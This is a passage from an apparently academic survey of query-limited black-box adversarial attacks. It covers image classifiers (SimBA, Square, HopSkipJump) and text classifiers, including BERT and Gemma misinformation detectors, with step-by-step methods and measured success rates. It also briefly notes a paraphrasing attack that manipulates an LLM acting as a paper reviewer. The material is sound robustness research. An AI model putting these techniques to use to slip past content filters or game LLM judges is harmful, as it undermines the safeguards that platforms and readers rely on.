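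In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, SimBA used a median of 944 queries and SimBA-DCT used 582. But SimBA-DCT's restricted search also rules out some solutions. In targeted attacks, its median was lower than SimBA's (4,854 queries against 7,038), but it failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while SimBA succeeded on all of them.

Guo and colleagues also tested SimBA on Google Cloud Vision with 50 images. They counted an attack as successful if the service no longer returned any of its original top three labels. SimBA succeeded on about 70% of the images within 5,000 queries each, and 5,000 queries cost $7.50 at the price they cite.

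### Random squares that shrink

The Square attack, the random search that earlier comparisons found so strong, spends only one query per step. For the ℓ∞ distance, it works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting the red, green and blue values of each stripe up or down at random by the full perturbation budget ε.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour, set all values in the square to the original plus ε or the original minus ε, again at random.
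3. Query the victim and keep the new square only if the margin loss falls.
4. Repeat with smaller squares as the search goes on, until the loss is negative or the queries run out.

Every colour value always differs from the original by exactly ε, except those already close to 0 or 1, so the search only has to decide whether each value goes up or down. A later square can also overwrite an earlier one, which lets the attack undo bad changes. SimBA can't do this because it never returns to a direction it has already tried.

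The square covers a share p of the image, so its side is √(p × w²), rounded to a whole number, for an image w pixels wide. The share starts at 5% and halves eight times. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the halvings come at queries 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. Other budgets stretch or compress this schedule. The table gives values for some of the stages for an image 224 pixels wide.

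| Share of image (p) | Side of square | Starts at query, budget of 10,000 | Starts at query, budget of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 pixels | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25% | 25 pixels | 50 | 5 |
| 0.31% | 13 pixels | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.16% | 9 pixels | 2,000 | 200 |
| 0.02% | 3 pixels | 8,000 | 800 |

The large squares make coarse changes early, and the small ones refine them. The attacker must choose the budget before starting, because it sets how fast the squares shrink.

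Square changes are well suited to attacking convolutional networks, which scan an image with small square filters. A change can affect a filter most when it covers the filter's whole window, and a square covers more complete windows than any other shape of the same area. For example, a 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete 3 × 3 windows, while a 3 × 12 rectangle with the same number of pixels contains only 10.

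Andriushchenko and colleagues measured how each design choice affects the number of queries, using ResNet-50 and ε = 0.05. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares cut this to 153, and giving each colour a single sign within the square cut it to 73. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average to 91.

The search also works better when it keeps only changes that lower the loss. Fu and colleagues tried a version of the Square attack that accepts a worse image half the time. Under this version, with 2,500 queries, an undefended WideResNet-50 still classified 36.4% of images correctly, compared with 1.6% under the standard attack. Keeping only apparent improvements is less reliable when the defender distorts the scores, because a lower observed loss may then be misleading.

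Random search can also succeed where following the gradient works poorly. One test used a classifier of handwritten digits trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, and limited the attacks to an L2 distance of 2 and 10,000 queries. The classifier's accuracy was 80.1% under Bandits, 87.6% under SimBA and 16.7% under the Square attack. A standard white-box attack with the real gradient and 100 restarts left it at 59.8%. The Square attack's success can't be due only to avoiding gradient estimation, because SimBA also avoids it and did worse than Bandits, which relies on it.

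### What 1,000 queries buy

The next table divides a budget by the cost of a step. It ignores the starting query and any separate checks for success.

| Method | Queries per step | Steps from 1,000 queries | Steps from 500 queries | What a step changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-by-value estimate, Inception v3 | 268,204 | 0 | 0 | Whole image |
| NES | 50 | 20 | 10 | Whole image |
| Bandits | 2 | 500 | 250 | Whole image |
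| SimBA | 1.4 to 1.5 | 667 to 714 | 333 to 357 | One colour value or wave |
| Square attack | 1 | 1,000 | 500 | One square, if accepted |

Each NES step uses 50 queries and each Square attack step uses one, so the number of steps alone does not determine which attack is better. If an NES attacker sends 10 queries per step instead of 50, the error in the estimate grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, but the same total number of queries allows five times as many steps. In principle the attacker gains, as long as the steps are small enough for the errors to average out.

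### Fewer queries, larger patterns

Tiles, low-frequency waves and squares all save queries because they change many neighbouring pixels together, in ways that classifiers respond to. This may also make the changes easier to see, since a block of pixels that all turn slightly greener has an edge and a shape. Pixel distances don't measure how noticeable such patterns are.

Published evidence on whether these changes are visible is mixed. Guo and colleagues describe the changes from both versions of SimBA as imperceptible. SimBA-DCT had the smaller average L2 distance of the two (3.06 against 3.98). Andriushchenko and colleagues say that all the ℓ∞ attacks they compared leave visible changes at ε = 0.05. Both judgements are the researchers' own, not viewers' ratings.

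The Square attack needs few queries at this limit partly because it changes the image so much. Its L2 distance of about 19 on a 224 × 224 photograph is roughly six times SimBA-DCT's average. At a smaller limit of ε = 4/255 (about 0.016), which the researchers call imperceptible, its average on ResNet-50 rose from 73 queries to 652.

### Published query counts

The table below gives the main published results from 2018 and 2019. All figures except those in the NES row come from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who ran most of the attacks themselves and took the targeted Bandits result from earlier work. Their means and medians cover only successful attacks.

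| Attack | Task and limit | Victim | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Targeted, ℓ∞ 0.05 | Inception v3 | 99.2% | not given | 11,550 |
| Bandits | Targeted, ℓ∞ 0.05 | Inception v3 | 92.5% | 25,341 | 18,053 |
| Square | Targeted, ℓ∞ 0.05 | Inception v3 | 100% | 4,584 | 2,859 |
| Bandits | Untargeted, ℓ∞ 0.05 | ResNet-50 | 98.6% | 727 | 136 |
| Square | Untargeted, ℓ∞ 0.05 | ResNet-50 | 100% | 73 | 11 |
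| Bandits | Untargeted, L2 5 | ResNet-50 | 93.2% | 939 | 392 |
| SimBA-DCT | Untargeted, L2 5 | ResNet-50 | 87.3% | 582 | 467 |
| Square | Untargeted, L2 5 | ResNet-50 | 99.3% | 616 | 170 |

SimBA-DCT has a lower mean query count than the Square attack in the L2 test only because it failed on more of the hard images. On images that all three attacks solved, SimBA-DCT needed 563 queries on average, while the Square attack needed 287. Bandits did worse than NES in the targeted test, so its advantage in untargeted attacks does not carry over to every task, at least without new settings.

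Settings and coding errors can change the reported number of queries severalfold. Guo and colleagues ran Bandits on ResNet-50 with default settings and reported an average of 5,251 queries and an 80.5% success rate, at an average L2 distance of 5. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported 939 queries and a 93.2% success rate with an L2 limit of 5. They had also fixed an error in the released code, which selected images using unstandardised pixel values even though the classifier was trained on standardised ones.

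### Small budgets and newer models

500 queries were often enough to fool the older classifiers. With ε = 0.05, the Square attack's median was 24 queries on Inception v3, 11 on ResNet-50 and 1 on VGG-16. On VGG-16, the opening stripes alone fooled the classifier on about half the images. With ε = 4/255, the medians were 391, 213 and 115. After allowing for failures, the attack succeeded on at least 47% of images within 391 queries on Inception v3, and on about half within 213 queries on ResNet-50. SimBA-DCT's original median was 582 queries, so it succeeded on fewer than half of images within 500.

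Fu and colleagues published more recent figures in 2026 for the Square attack on three undefended classifiers. They used 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, but with budgets well above 500 queries.

| Victim | Success, ℓ∞ 0.05, 2,500 queries | Success, L2 10, 1,500 queries |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 98.4% | 91.9% |
| RegNet-Y 1.6GF | 96.9% | 91.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 84.9% | 81.5% |

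MaxViT-T withstood the attack on 15.1% of images, even after 2,500 queries and with changes large enough to be visible. The L2 test also allowed twice the distance used on the older classifiers. These totals don't show how many images the attack had already solved after 500 queries.

*BlackboxBench* likewise found that ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 resist query-based attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. It attributes this to smoother decision boundaries, the borders in the space of images where the classifier's decision changes. Another possible reason is that stripes and squares exploit convolutional filters. ViT-B/16 relies instead on attention, which compares distant parts of an image, and MaxViT-T combines both. The filters can explain only part of the difference, because ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network and also resists these attacks.

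Fu and colleagues used only the Square attack, citing BlackboxBench for its rank as the strongest score-based attack, and found Bandits too weak in initial tests. BlackboxBench itself ranks MCG first. MCG also uses surrogate models, so the Square attack's results may understate what an attacker with surrogates could achieve on these classifiers in 500 queries. A smaller perturbation budget would make the attack harder. On ResNet-50, reducing ε from 0.05 to 4/255 raised the Square attack's average query count ninefold, and a similar increase on MaxViT-T would protect many more images from a 500-query attack.

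## Replacing words and rephrasing text within 50 queries

An attacker who sees a text classifier's confidence scores can use them to guide the search, much as with an image. But each change replaces a word or phrase, and most replacements damage the meaning or the grammar. The attacker has to find the few words the decision depends on, then find a substitute for each that a reader would accept. Most score-based attacks on text do these two tasks in separate stages.

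### Ranking words, then replacing them

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) is a typical example. It uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to suggest substitute words. Its targets were mainly classifiers also built on BERT.

In the first stage, the attack hides one word at a time behind a blank and queries the victim. The importance of word wᵢ in a text S is the resulting fall in the score for the correct class y:

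I(wᵢ) = o_y(S) − o_y(S without wᵢ)

Suppose a classifier gives "a charming film with a weak ending" a score of 0.90 for "positive". Hiding "charming" lowers the score to 0.35, so the word's importance is 0.55. Hiding only "weak" raises the score to 0.97, so its importance is −0.07. BERT-ATTACK tries replacing words in order of importance, starting with the highest.

In the second stage, BERT processes the text once on the attacker's own machine and proposes K substitutes for every word, which uses no queries. Li and colleagues leave the original word visible because a model given only "I like the" and a blank could suggest "dog" as easily as "cat". They also discard very common function words and, for sentiment classifiers, antonyms, since BERT does not separate synonyms from opposites. The attack then tries the remaining substitutes for the most important word, one query each. If none changes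 the decision, it keeps the one that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word. This greedy search never returns to an earlier choice.

Li and colleagues tested how much the ranking helps on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs. The victim's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 7.9% when BERT-ATTACK replaced the most important words first, but only to 20.2% when it replaced words in random order. The random order also altered more of the text (12.2% of words against 8.8%). The effect was larger for TextFooler, which ranks words in a similar way. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reports that choosing words at random raised the victim's accuracy under attack by more than 45% on three datasets. That test held the share of altered words fixed, so the attack could not make up for poor choices by changing more words.

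Neither test limited the number of queries. With a tight budget, the queries that the ranking uses are no longer available for trying substitutes.

### Where the 50 queries go

For a text of n words, BERT-ATTACK sends one query for the original, n to rank the words, and up to K for each word it tries to replace. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) ran it with 48 substitutes per word (K = 48) in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*. At that setting, the attack could use 73 queries on a 24-word sentence just to try every substitute for the first word it targets.

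The table compares attacks on BERT classifiers with and without a limit of 50 queries per text, across four misinformation tasks. Przybyła and colleagues tested TREPAT, their rephrasing attack, on these tasks with the limit. The results without a limit come from an earlier evaluation on the same tasks, which *TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024* (Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter, 2024) reproduces.

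| Texts | Average words | Queries left after ranking an average text | BERT-ATTACK success, 50 queries | Success, no limit | Mean queries, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda sentences | 24 | 25 | 35% | 70% | 80 |
| Claims with evidence | 41 | 8 | 31% | 77% | 147 |
| Rumour threads | 320 | 0 | 5% | 44% | 774 |
| News articles | 709 | 0 | 0% | 96% | 648 |

Without a query limit, news articles were the easiest texts to attack, because a long article offers many words to change. With a limit of 50, BERT-ATTACK failed on every article because it used all 50 queries before trying a substitute. Its few successes on rumour threads presumably came from short threads.

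The average article length is uncertain. The table lists 709 words, but *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* gives 314 for the same news task. The lower figure fits better with the 648 queries that BERT-ATTACK used without a limit, which are too few for one query per word in a 709-word article. With either figure, ranking the words in an average article takes more than six times the 50-query budget.

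Przybyła and colleagues therefore built a variant, F-BERT-ATTACK, that skips the ranking and takes the words in random order, so that even its first queries can test substitutes. Against the BERT classifiers, it succeeded on 11% of news articles, where the original had failed on all of them. On propaganda sentences, the two attacks succeeded equally often. On fact-checking claims, the variant succeeded 17% of the time and the original 31%, even though the original's ranking leaves only eight queries for substitutes on an average claim. The original also had the higher BODEGA score against the other three fact-checking classifiers, possibly because fact-checking classifiers depend on very few words, such as a name or a date, so a random order wastes most of its queries on words that do not matter.

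### A wider search that needs more queries

A greedy search can choose a poor first substitution and then need several more to compensate for it. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partly altered versions of the text. *BeamAttack* (2023) applied this method to word replacement and reported that beam search altered fewer words than greedy search on some datasets but needed more queries. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues later built their own BeamAttack for the InCrediblAE contest, where it came second on the automatic score.

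Their version has three settings. The branching factor b is the number of substitutes it tries for a word, the beam size k is the number of versions it keeps, and the hypothesis count h is the number of successful versions it collects before stopping. It works as follows:

1. Rank the words by importance.
2. Make b versions of the text, each with a different substitute for the first word on the list, and query the victim with each.
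3. Keep the k versions that lower the score for the original class most.
4. Try b substitutes for the next word in each of these, which takes k × b queries, and again keep the best k.
5. Stop after h versions have changed the decision, and return the one closest in meaning to the original according to BLEURT.

At any step the attack can also delete a word or leave it alone. The final choice by BLEURT costs no queries.

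Beam search did much better than greedy search when queries were unlimited. Against the BERT classifier for news articles, BeamAttack had a BODEGA score of 0.84, compared with 0.60 for BERT-ATTACK, but used 4,328 queries per article instead of 648. On rumour threads it used 10,619. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also tried a beam size of 100 on propaganda sentences, which took 16,500 queries per sentence.

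Some of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' attacks used LIME to rank words by how much each contributes to the victim model's decision. LIME estimates this by querying the victim with many randomly altered copies of a text and fitting a simple model to the outputs. They reduced the number of copies from the default of 5,000 to 500, which is still ten times the 50 queries that Przybyła and colleagues allow for the whole attack.

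Even BeamAttack's smallest settings need more than 50 queries. With k = 10 and b = 10, a 24-word sentence takes 25 queries for the original and the ranking, and ten more for the first word. The second word needs 100, but only 15 remain. BeamAttack also keeps searching after its first success until it has found h successful versions. With a limit of 50 queries and h = 5, it succeeded against the BERT classifiers on 24% of propaganda sentences, 10% of claims, 4% of rumour threads and no news articles.

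A large search can also select bad substitutes. BeamAttack gets its candidates from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, which proposes words that fit the gap regardless of the original word's meaning. The search then picks the candidates that lower the score most. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* reports that BeamAttack inserted "advertisement" in 488 cases and changed "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" to "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants".

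### How TREPAT turns a rephrasing into small edits

TREPAT uses a language model to rewrite whole passages, so it can change phrases as well as single words. These rewrites usually change more of the text than is necessary for the attack, so TREPAT splits each one into separate edits and searches for a small set that changes the victim model's decision.

Small language models tend to drop parts of a long text when they rewrite it, so TREPAT splits the text first. It separates a claim from its evidence, then splits the text at line breaks and between sentences. It also splits sentences at commas, colons, dashes and quotation marks if each piece has at least 60 characters. In preliminary tests, shorter pieces gave the language model too little context and lost their meaning.

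To rephrase text, the attacker uses a language model to rewrite each piece five ways, telling it to change as little as possible. Przybyła and colleagues compared six such models with between 1 billion and 9 billion parameters, using 400 development texts per task. The choice of model made little difference, and the smallest had the best BODEGA score on both rumours and news. They chose OLMo, with 7 billion parameters, because its developers publish more about how they built it. They also compared six instructions, such as "simplify" and "paraphrase". The best instruction for each task moved the text away from its usual style, asking for a less formal style on news, propaganda and encyclopaedic claims and a more formal one on social media threads.

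**Extracting edits.** TREPAT compares each rewrite with the original using the Wagner-Fischer algorithm, a standard way to compute edit distance. Here the algorithm works on tokens, which are words or punctuation marks, instead of characters. It fills in a table in which D(i, j) is the smallest number of additions, deletions and replacements that turn the first i tokens of the original into the first j tokens of the rewrite:

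D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ]

The three terms stand for deleting a token, adding one, and replacing one with another. The value c is 0 if the two tokens are identical and 1 if they differ. Tracing the path with the smallest total back through the table gives the list of operations, and TREPAT joins neighbouring operations into one edit.

Przybyła and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent." A language model rewrote it as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." The comparison yields six operations, which form three edits:

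| Original | Rewrite | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| rise of | surge in | Two replacements |
| is resulting in | has caused | Two replacements and one deletion |
| discontent | unease | One replacement |

BERT-ATTACK replaces one word at a time, so it could not make the second edit. TREPAT discards edits that only add or only delete text. These often arise when the language model has moved a phrase, and applying only the deletion or only the addition would lose or duplicate information. TREPAT also discards any edit that changes more than two thirds of a piece or more than one third of the whole text.

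**Combining edits.** TREPAT applies the edits to the original text and queries the victim model with the edited versions. It ranks the versions by how far they lower the probability of the original class, keeps the best five, and adds further edits to those. Two edits can't change the same words. If the edits run out, the language model rewrites the best version so far and the process starts again.

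The three edits in the food-price sentence allow only seven altered versions, so the search could try them all. With 20 edits that do not overlap, there are more than a million combinations. A search that keeps five versions would use 20 queries to test each edit alone, and would then have up to 85 pairs to test. A limit of 50 queries leaves 30 for this step, enough to test about a third of those pairs.

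This search depends on the victim's numerical score. If the victim returned only "credible" or "not credible", all the unsuccessful versions would get the same label, and TREPAT would have no basis for choosing which five to keep. The results with 50 queries therefore apply only to attackers who can see the score.

### Results with 50 queries

Przybyła and colleagues tested two variants. TREPAT-full follows all the steps above, while TREPAT-simple sends the rewrites without breaking them into edits. They attacked four victim models for each of the four tasks: a small recurrent neural network (BiLSTM), BERT, and versions of Google's Gemma language model with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the BODEGA scores for the BERT victims, with success rates in brackets. BODEGA scores combine success with similarity of meaning and spelling.

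| Attack | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.23 (35%) | 0.23 (31%) | 0.03 (5%) | 0.00 (0%) |
| F-BERT-ATTACK | 0.23 (35%) | 0.12 (17%) | 0.03 (6%) | 0.07 (11%) |
| BeamAttack | 0.17 (24%) | 0.09 (10%) | 0.03 (4%) | 0.00 (0%) |
| TREPAT-simple | 0.16 (56%) | 0.38 (64%) | 0.10 (17%) | 0.26 (30%) |
| TREPAT-full | 0.23 (39%) | 0.33 (44%) | 0.12 (14%) | 0.17 (19%) |

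Breaking the rewrites into edits, as TREPAT-full does, kept the altered texts closer to the originals but reduced the number of successes. In fact checking, the average semantic score of the successful texts was 0.82 for TREPAT-full and 0.73 for TREPAT-simple. The trade-off was worthwhile on short propaganda sentences, where a rewrite can replace most of the text and lower the similarity scores. Rewriting one sentence of a news article barely changes the article's similarity to the original, so TREPAT-simple had the higher BODEGA score there as well as the higher success rate. A long article also yields far more edits than 50 queries can test one by one, whereas a whole rewrite makes several changes in a single query.

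One of the two TREPAT variants had the best BODEGA score in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and victim, counting a tie with BERT-ATTACK on propaganda detection. The exception was propaganda detection with the larger Gemma model, where BERT-ATTACK scored 0.25 and TREPAT-full 0.24. Counting the better variant each time favours TREPAT, because an attacker would have to know in advance which one to use. On its own, TREPAT-full matched or beat all three word-replacement attacks in 13 combinations, and TREPAT-simple beat them in 12.

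Some of the improvement on news articles comes from skipping the ranking stage, which helps whether or not a language model rewrites the text. Against the smaller Gemma model, F-BERT-ATTACK changed the decision on 28% of articles, more than TREPAT-simple (23%) or TREPAT-full (15%). TREPAT-simple still had a slightly higher BODEGA score (0.20 against 0.19) because its texts stayed closer in meaning to the originals. On the rumour threads, where skipping the ranking helped much less, both TREPAT variants beat every word-replacement attack against all four victims.

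The two Gemma models were not consistently harder to fool than the older classifiers. TREPAT-simple succeeded on 75% of propaganda sentences against the larger Gemma model and 56% against BERT, but in fact checking it succeeded on 55% of examples against the same Gemma model and 64% against BERT.

Przybyła and colleagues then repeated the comparison with limits of 10, 100 and 250 queries. Averaged over all tasks and victims, both TREPAT variants clearly beat the other attacks from 10 to 100 queries, and BeamAttack's advantage appeared only at 250. The test probably understates how well beam search over single words can work with few queries. Przybyła and colleagues redesigned BERT-ATTACK but only gave BeamAttack the lowest settings that its developers had considered, and they acknowledge that further tuning could help BeamAttack. An obvious step would be to skip the ranking and shrink the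 beam to five versions, the number TREPAT keeps.

Rephrasing text can still take many queries. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes an attack that rewrites the abstracts of scientific papers so that a language model gives them better reviews. The attack uses 2,048 queries, about 40 times the 50-query limit, though it tries to raise a review score rather than change a yes-or-no decision.

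### How people judged the altered texts

The BODEGA score relies on BLEURT to measure meaning, so Przybyła and colleagues also asked two linguists to compare the texts. They took a random 20% of the cases in which both TREPAT and the best of the three word-replacement attacks for that task and victim had succeeded. This gave 350 comparisons: 165 from propaganda detection, 100 from fact checking, 41 from rumour detection and 44 from news. In each comparison, a linguist saw the original and the two altered versions, without knowing which attack had made which, and chose the version that better preserved the meaning and the one that sounded more natural and authentic. The percentages below exclude answers of "both" or "neither", which were also allowed.

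| Task | Preferred TREPAT for meaning | Preferred TREPAT for naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 64% | 53% |
| Fact checking | 66% | 40% |
| Rumours | 69% | 52% |
| News articles | 75% | 59% |

TREPAT preserved meaning better in every task. Its lead in naturalness was small for propaganda and rumours, and the linguists preferred the word-replacement attack in 60% of fact-checking cases.

The fact-checking examples suggest why. BERT-ATTACK changed the year in the claim about *Hannah and Her Sisters*, which made the claim false but left an ordinary sentence. TREPAT's version calls the film "an american 1986 american movie", which is clumsy but still true. Such repetition was a frequent fault. In another example, TREPAT repeated a statement that the American footballer Colin Kaepernick was selected in the 2011 draft, overwriting the name of the team that had selected him. The claim to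 be checked was about that team, so the rewrite removed relevant evidence as well as sounding odd.

The linguists compared the two versions with each other, so they could prefer TREPAT's even if both versions had changed the meaning. The 66% for fact checking therefore does not mean that 66% of TREPAT's texts were valid adversarial examples. When both linguists judged a text and made a clear choice, they agreed in 75% of cases about meaning and 63% about naturalness. Guessing between two options would give about 50% agreement. With at most 41 rumour threads, a split of 52% to 48% shows no real preference.

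Przybyła and colleagues also found that the language models often replace crude or offensive wording with euphemisms, which fit badly into the angry or partisan texts that misinformation filters classify. TREPAT's limits on edit size remove most of these euphemisms but leave the attacker fewer edits to choose from.

### Working out the substitutions in advance

An attacker can also avoid the ranking stage by learning beforehand which substitutions tend to work. Enhos and colleagues did this for classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. They took the 200 most frequent words in a large collection of IMDb reviews, excluding function words and names. For each word, they chose 100 reviews that contained it, attacked each review repeatedly with a modified TextFooler until they had 100 successes, and recorded every substitution that helped.

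They then gave each substitution, from a word w to a word w′, a score:

Score(w → w′) = C + L + F − S ± ε

C is the average fall in the victim's confidence in the correct label, and L is the substitution's contribution according to an adapted version of LIME. F is the number of times the substitution changed the label, divided by the number of times the attack replaced w at all. S is a penalty for changing the meaning. The last term, ε, rewards substitutions that succeed in later attacks and penalises those that fail.

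The result is two dictionaries, one for changing positive labels to negative and one for the reverse. They have little in common. For example, replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" can turn a positive label negative, but replacing "brainy" with "brilliant" does not reliably do the opposite. To attack a new review, the program queries the victim once for the current label, then applies up to 30 of the highest-scoring substitutions from the matching dictionary, stopping when the label changes. It then undoes each substitution in turn to see whether the attack works without it, so some of the queries go towards making the final text more natural.

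The table shows results for a BERT classifier on 1,000 reviews. E2A, the closest competing method, uses a separate collection of texts to learn which words matter, but it does not rank the substitutes.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 99.6% | 787 |
| TextFooler | 99.0% | 107 |
| E2A | 99.4% | 39.3 |
| Dictionary from the victim | 98.5% | 29.1 |
| Dictionary from the victim, after 2,000 earlier attacks | 99.7% | 27.5 |
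| Dictionary from a similar model | 97.7% | 31.2 |

Film reviews in a similar test by Li and colleagues averaged 215 words, so 27.5 queries is about an eighth of what BERT-ATTACK would need just to rank the words. The saving over older attacks is harder to estimate. Li and colleagues reported 454 queries for BERT-ATTACK and 1,134 for TextFooler on IMDb reviews, which reverses the order in the table. Differences in settings or code can evidently change these averages tenfold.

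The figure of 27.5 also excludes the queries used in preparation. Collecting 100 successes on each of 100 reviews for each of 200 words takes 2 million successful attacks, although the paper elsewhere gives a total of 100,000. Even at one query per attack, an attacker who built the dictionary by querying the victim would have to attack about 25,000 reviews before using fewer queries in total than TextFooler, or about 1,260 if the total was 100,000. The last improvement requires 2,000 earlier attacks, which use roughly 58,000 queries and then save only 1.6 queries per review.

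The dictionary from a similar model is therefore more useful to an attacker who can send few queries, because preparing it sends none to the victim model. The attack still succeeded on 97.7% of reviews, with an average of 31 queries. A dictionary made from BERT also worked on two older types of neural network, with success rates above 96% and averages of 34 and 35 queries. But Enhos and colleagues tested only film reviews with two possible labels, where words such as "brilliant" strongly influence the label and recur across reviews. The label of a rumour thread or a factual claim may depend on a name that appears in no dictionary.

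Five English teachers read 100 of the altered reviews and on average gave 95.6 of them the original label, so the changes rarely reversed the sentiment for a human reader. But the teachers rated the reviews' similarity to the originals at only 3.6 out of 5 and often described the sentences as "clunky" or "unnatural". The adjustment for past success makes this worse, because it favors substitutions that have changed the model's label, regardless of their effect on the meaning.

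Two word-replacement attacks, *LBA* (2026) and *PivotAttack* (2026), also work with small query budgets, but they use only the victim model's final label, not its confidence scores.

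## Searching when only the final label is returned

An attacker who sees only the victim model's final label cannot tell whether a small change to the original has helped, because the label usually stays the same. Most label-only attacks therefore start from an input that the model already gets wrong, such as an image of random noise, and move it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong.

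In a reverse search, the attacker starts with an input that already fools the victim and uses queries to make it resemble the original. The attacker makes nearly all of these queries near the decision boundary, where a label is most informative because a slight change to the input can reverse it.

### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), is a random walk along the boundary. It works as follows:

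1. Choose a starting image. For an untargeted attack, draw images of random noise until the victim returns a label other than the original one. For a targeted attack, take any image from the target class.
2. Add a small random change, adjusted so that the distance from the original stays the same. Query the victim, and discard the change if the label is no longer wrong.
3. Otherwise, move a short way straight towards the original and query again. Keep the new image only if the label is still wrong.
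4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queries run out or the moves towards the original become negligible.

The attack adjusts the size of both moves as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of a sideways move, about half of these moves should stay on the wrong side of it. When far fewer do, the attack shortens them. It also shortens the move towards the original when that move fails too often.

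This search needs only a yes-or-no test, so it also works for goals such as removing the correct class from the top five labels or raising the error rate of a speech transcript. Brendel and colleagues used it on two Clarifai models that recognise brands and celebrities. With enough queries, its changes were about as small as those of gradient-based attacks. On ResNet-50, the median squared change per colour value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini and Wagner attack, which both require full access to the model.

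The Boundary Attack's weakness is the number of queries it needs. A failed move shows that its direction leads back to the correct label, but the attack discards this information and draws another direction at random.

### HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump keeps the failed moves and uses them to estimate which way the boundary faces. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, define φ(x′) as 1 if the label of x′ is wrong and −1 if it is not. Each iteration has three stages:

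1. Find the boundary by binary search. Query the image halfway between the current one and the original, keep the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeat until the gap is tiny. Take the end that still fools the victim.
2. Estimate the direction that leads most directly into the wrong region. Add n small random changes to the boundary image, query each result and combine the answers.
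3. Move from the boundary in the estimated direction. If the result does not fool the victim, halve the step and try again.

The next binary search then brings the image back towards the original. The estimate in the second stage is

direction ≈ (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ (φ(x_b + δuᵢ) − φ̄) uᵢ

where x_b is the boundary image, u₁ to uₙ are random directions of length 1, δ is the size of each probe, and φ̄ is the average of the n answers. Probes that fool the victim pull the estimate towards their own direction, and the others push it away. Subtracting φ̄ corrects for a boundary image that lies slightly to one side. If 60 of 100 probes fool the victim, φ̄ is 0.2, so those 60 have a weight of 0.8 and the other 40 a weight of −1.2. The two groups then count equally.

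An invented example in two dimensions shows why moving away from the boundary helps. The original is at (0, 0), and the victim misclassifies every point above the line y = 1, so the nearest point that fools it is just above (0, 1). The attack has reached the boundary at (3, 1), which is 3.16 from the original. The best direction to move is straight up. In iteration t, the attack first tries a step equal to the current distance divided by √t, so in the first iteration it moves up by 3.16, to (3, 4.16). The line from there to the original crosses the boundary at (0.72, 1), which is only 1.23 from the original. A second iteration reduces the distance to 1.07.

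### Counting the queries in one iteration

For an image with d colour values and the L2 distance, the binary search stops when the gap is d^(−3/2) of its initial length. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the search takes 26 queries. Iteration t also uses 100√t probes and at least one query for the step search.

| Iteration | Binary search | Probes | Step search, at least | Running total |
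|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 100 | 1 | 127 |
| 2 | 26 | 141 | 1 | 295 |
| 3 | 26 | 173 | 1 | 495 |
| 4 | 26 | 200 | 1 | 722 |
| 5 | 26 | 224 | 1 | 973 |

A final binary search brings the total to 999. A budget of 1,000 queries therefore allows about five iterations, not counting the queries used to find a starting image, and a budget of 500 allows fewer than three.

The estimated direction is much less accurate for a real image than in the two-dimensional example. For n probes around a point on a flat boundary, in an image with d values, the expected cosine similarity between the estimate and the best direction is about √(2n / πd), which is 0.02 for 100 probes and 150,528 values. With exact slopes in place of yes-or-no answers, it would be √(n/d), or 0.026. Near the boundary, labels are therefore nearly as useful as scores for estimating the direction. The label-only attacker needs more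 queries because each iteration must first find the boundary again, and because the search starts far from the original image.

The probes are also extremely small. Their size δ is the current distance divided by d, so at an L2 distance of 30 a typical probe changes each colour value by about half a millionth of the full range. Ordinary image files store colours in steps of 1/255, so such a change would be lost to rounding when the probe is saved. The published figures therefore apply to a victim model that accepts unrounded values.

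Chen and colleagues prove that the search converges if the attacker knows the exact gradient and there are only two classes. Even then, it may settle at a point on the boundary that is closer to the original than its neighbours but not the closest overall.

### Dividing queries between early and late iterations

HopSkipJump uses more probes in each iteration than in the one before. Early on, the image is so far from the original that even a poor direction brings it much closer. Later, little improvement is possible, and a poor direction can cancel it.

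In *GeoDA*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) worked out how fast the batches should grow. The GeoDA attack estimates the direction from yes-or-no probes, much as HopSkipJump does, then returns to the original and searches outwards along that direction until the label changes. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r, a direction whose cosine similarity with the shortest route is c meets it at distance r/c. Doubling the similarity halves the distance but takes about four times as many probes.

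The boundary is slightly curved, so one estimate is not enough, however accurate. After T iterations, GeoDA's distance exceeds the smallest possible distance r by at most

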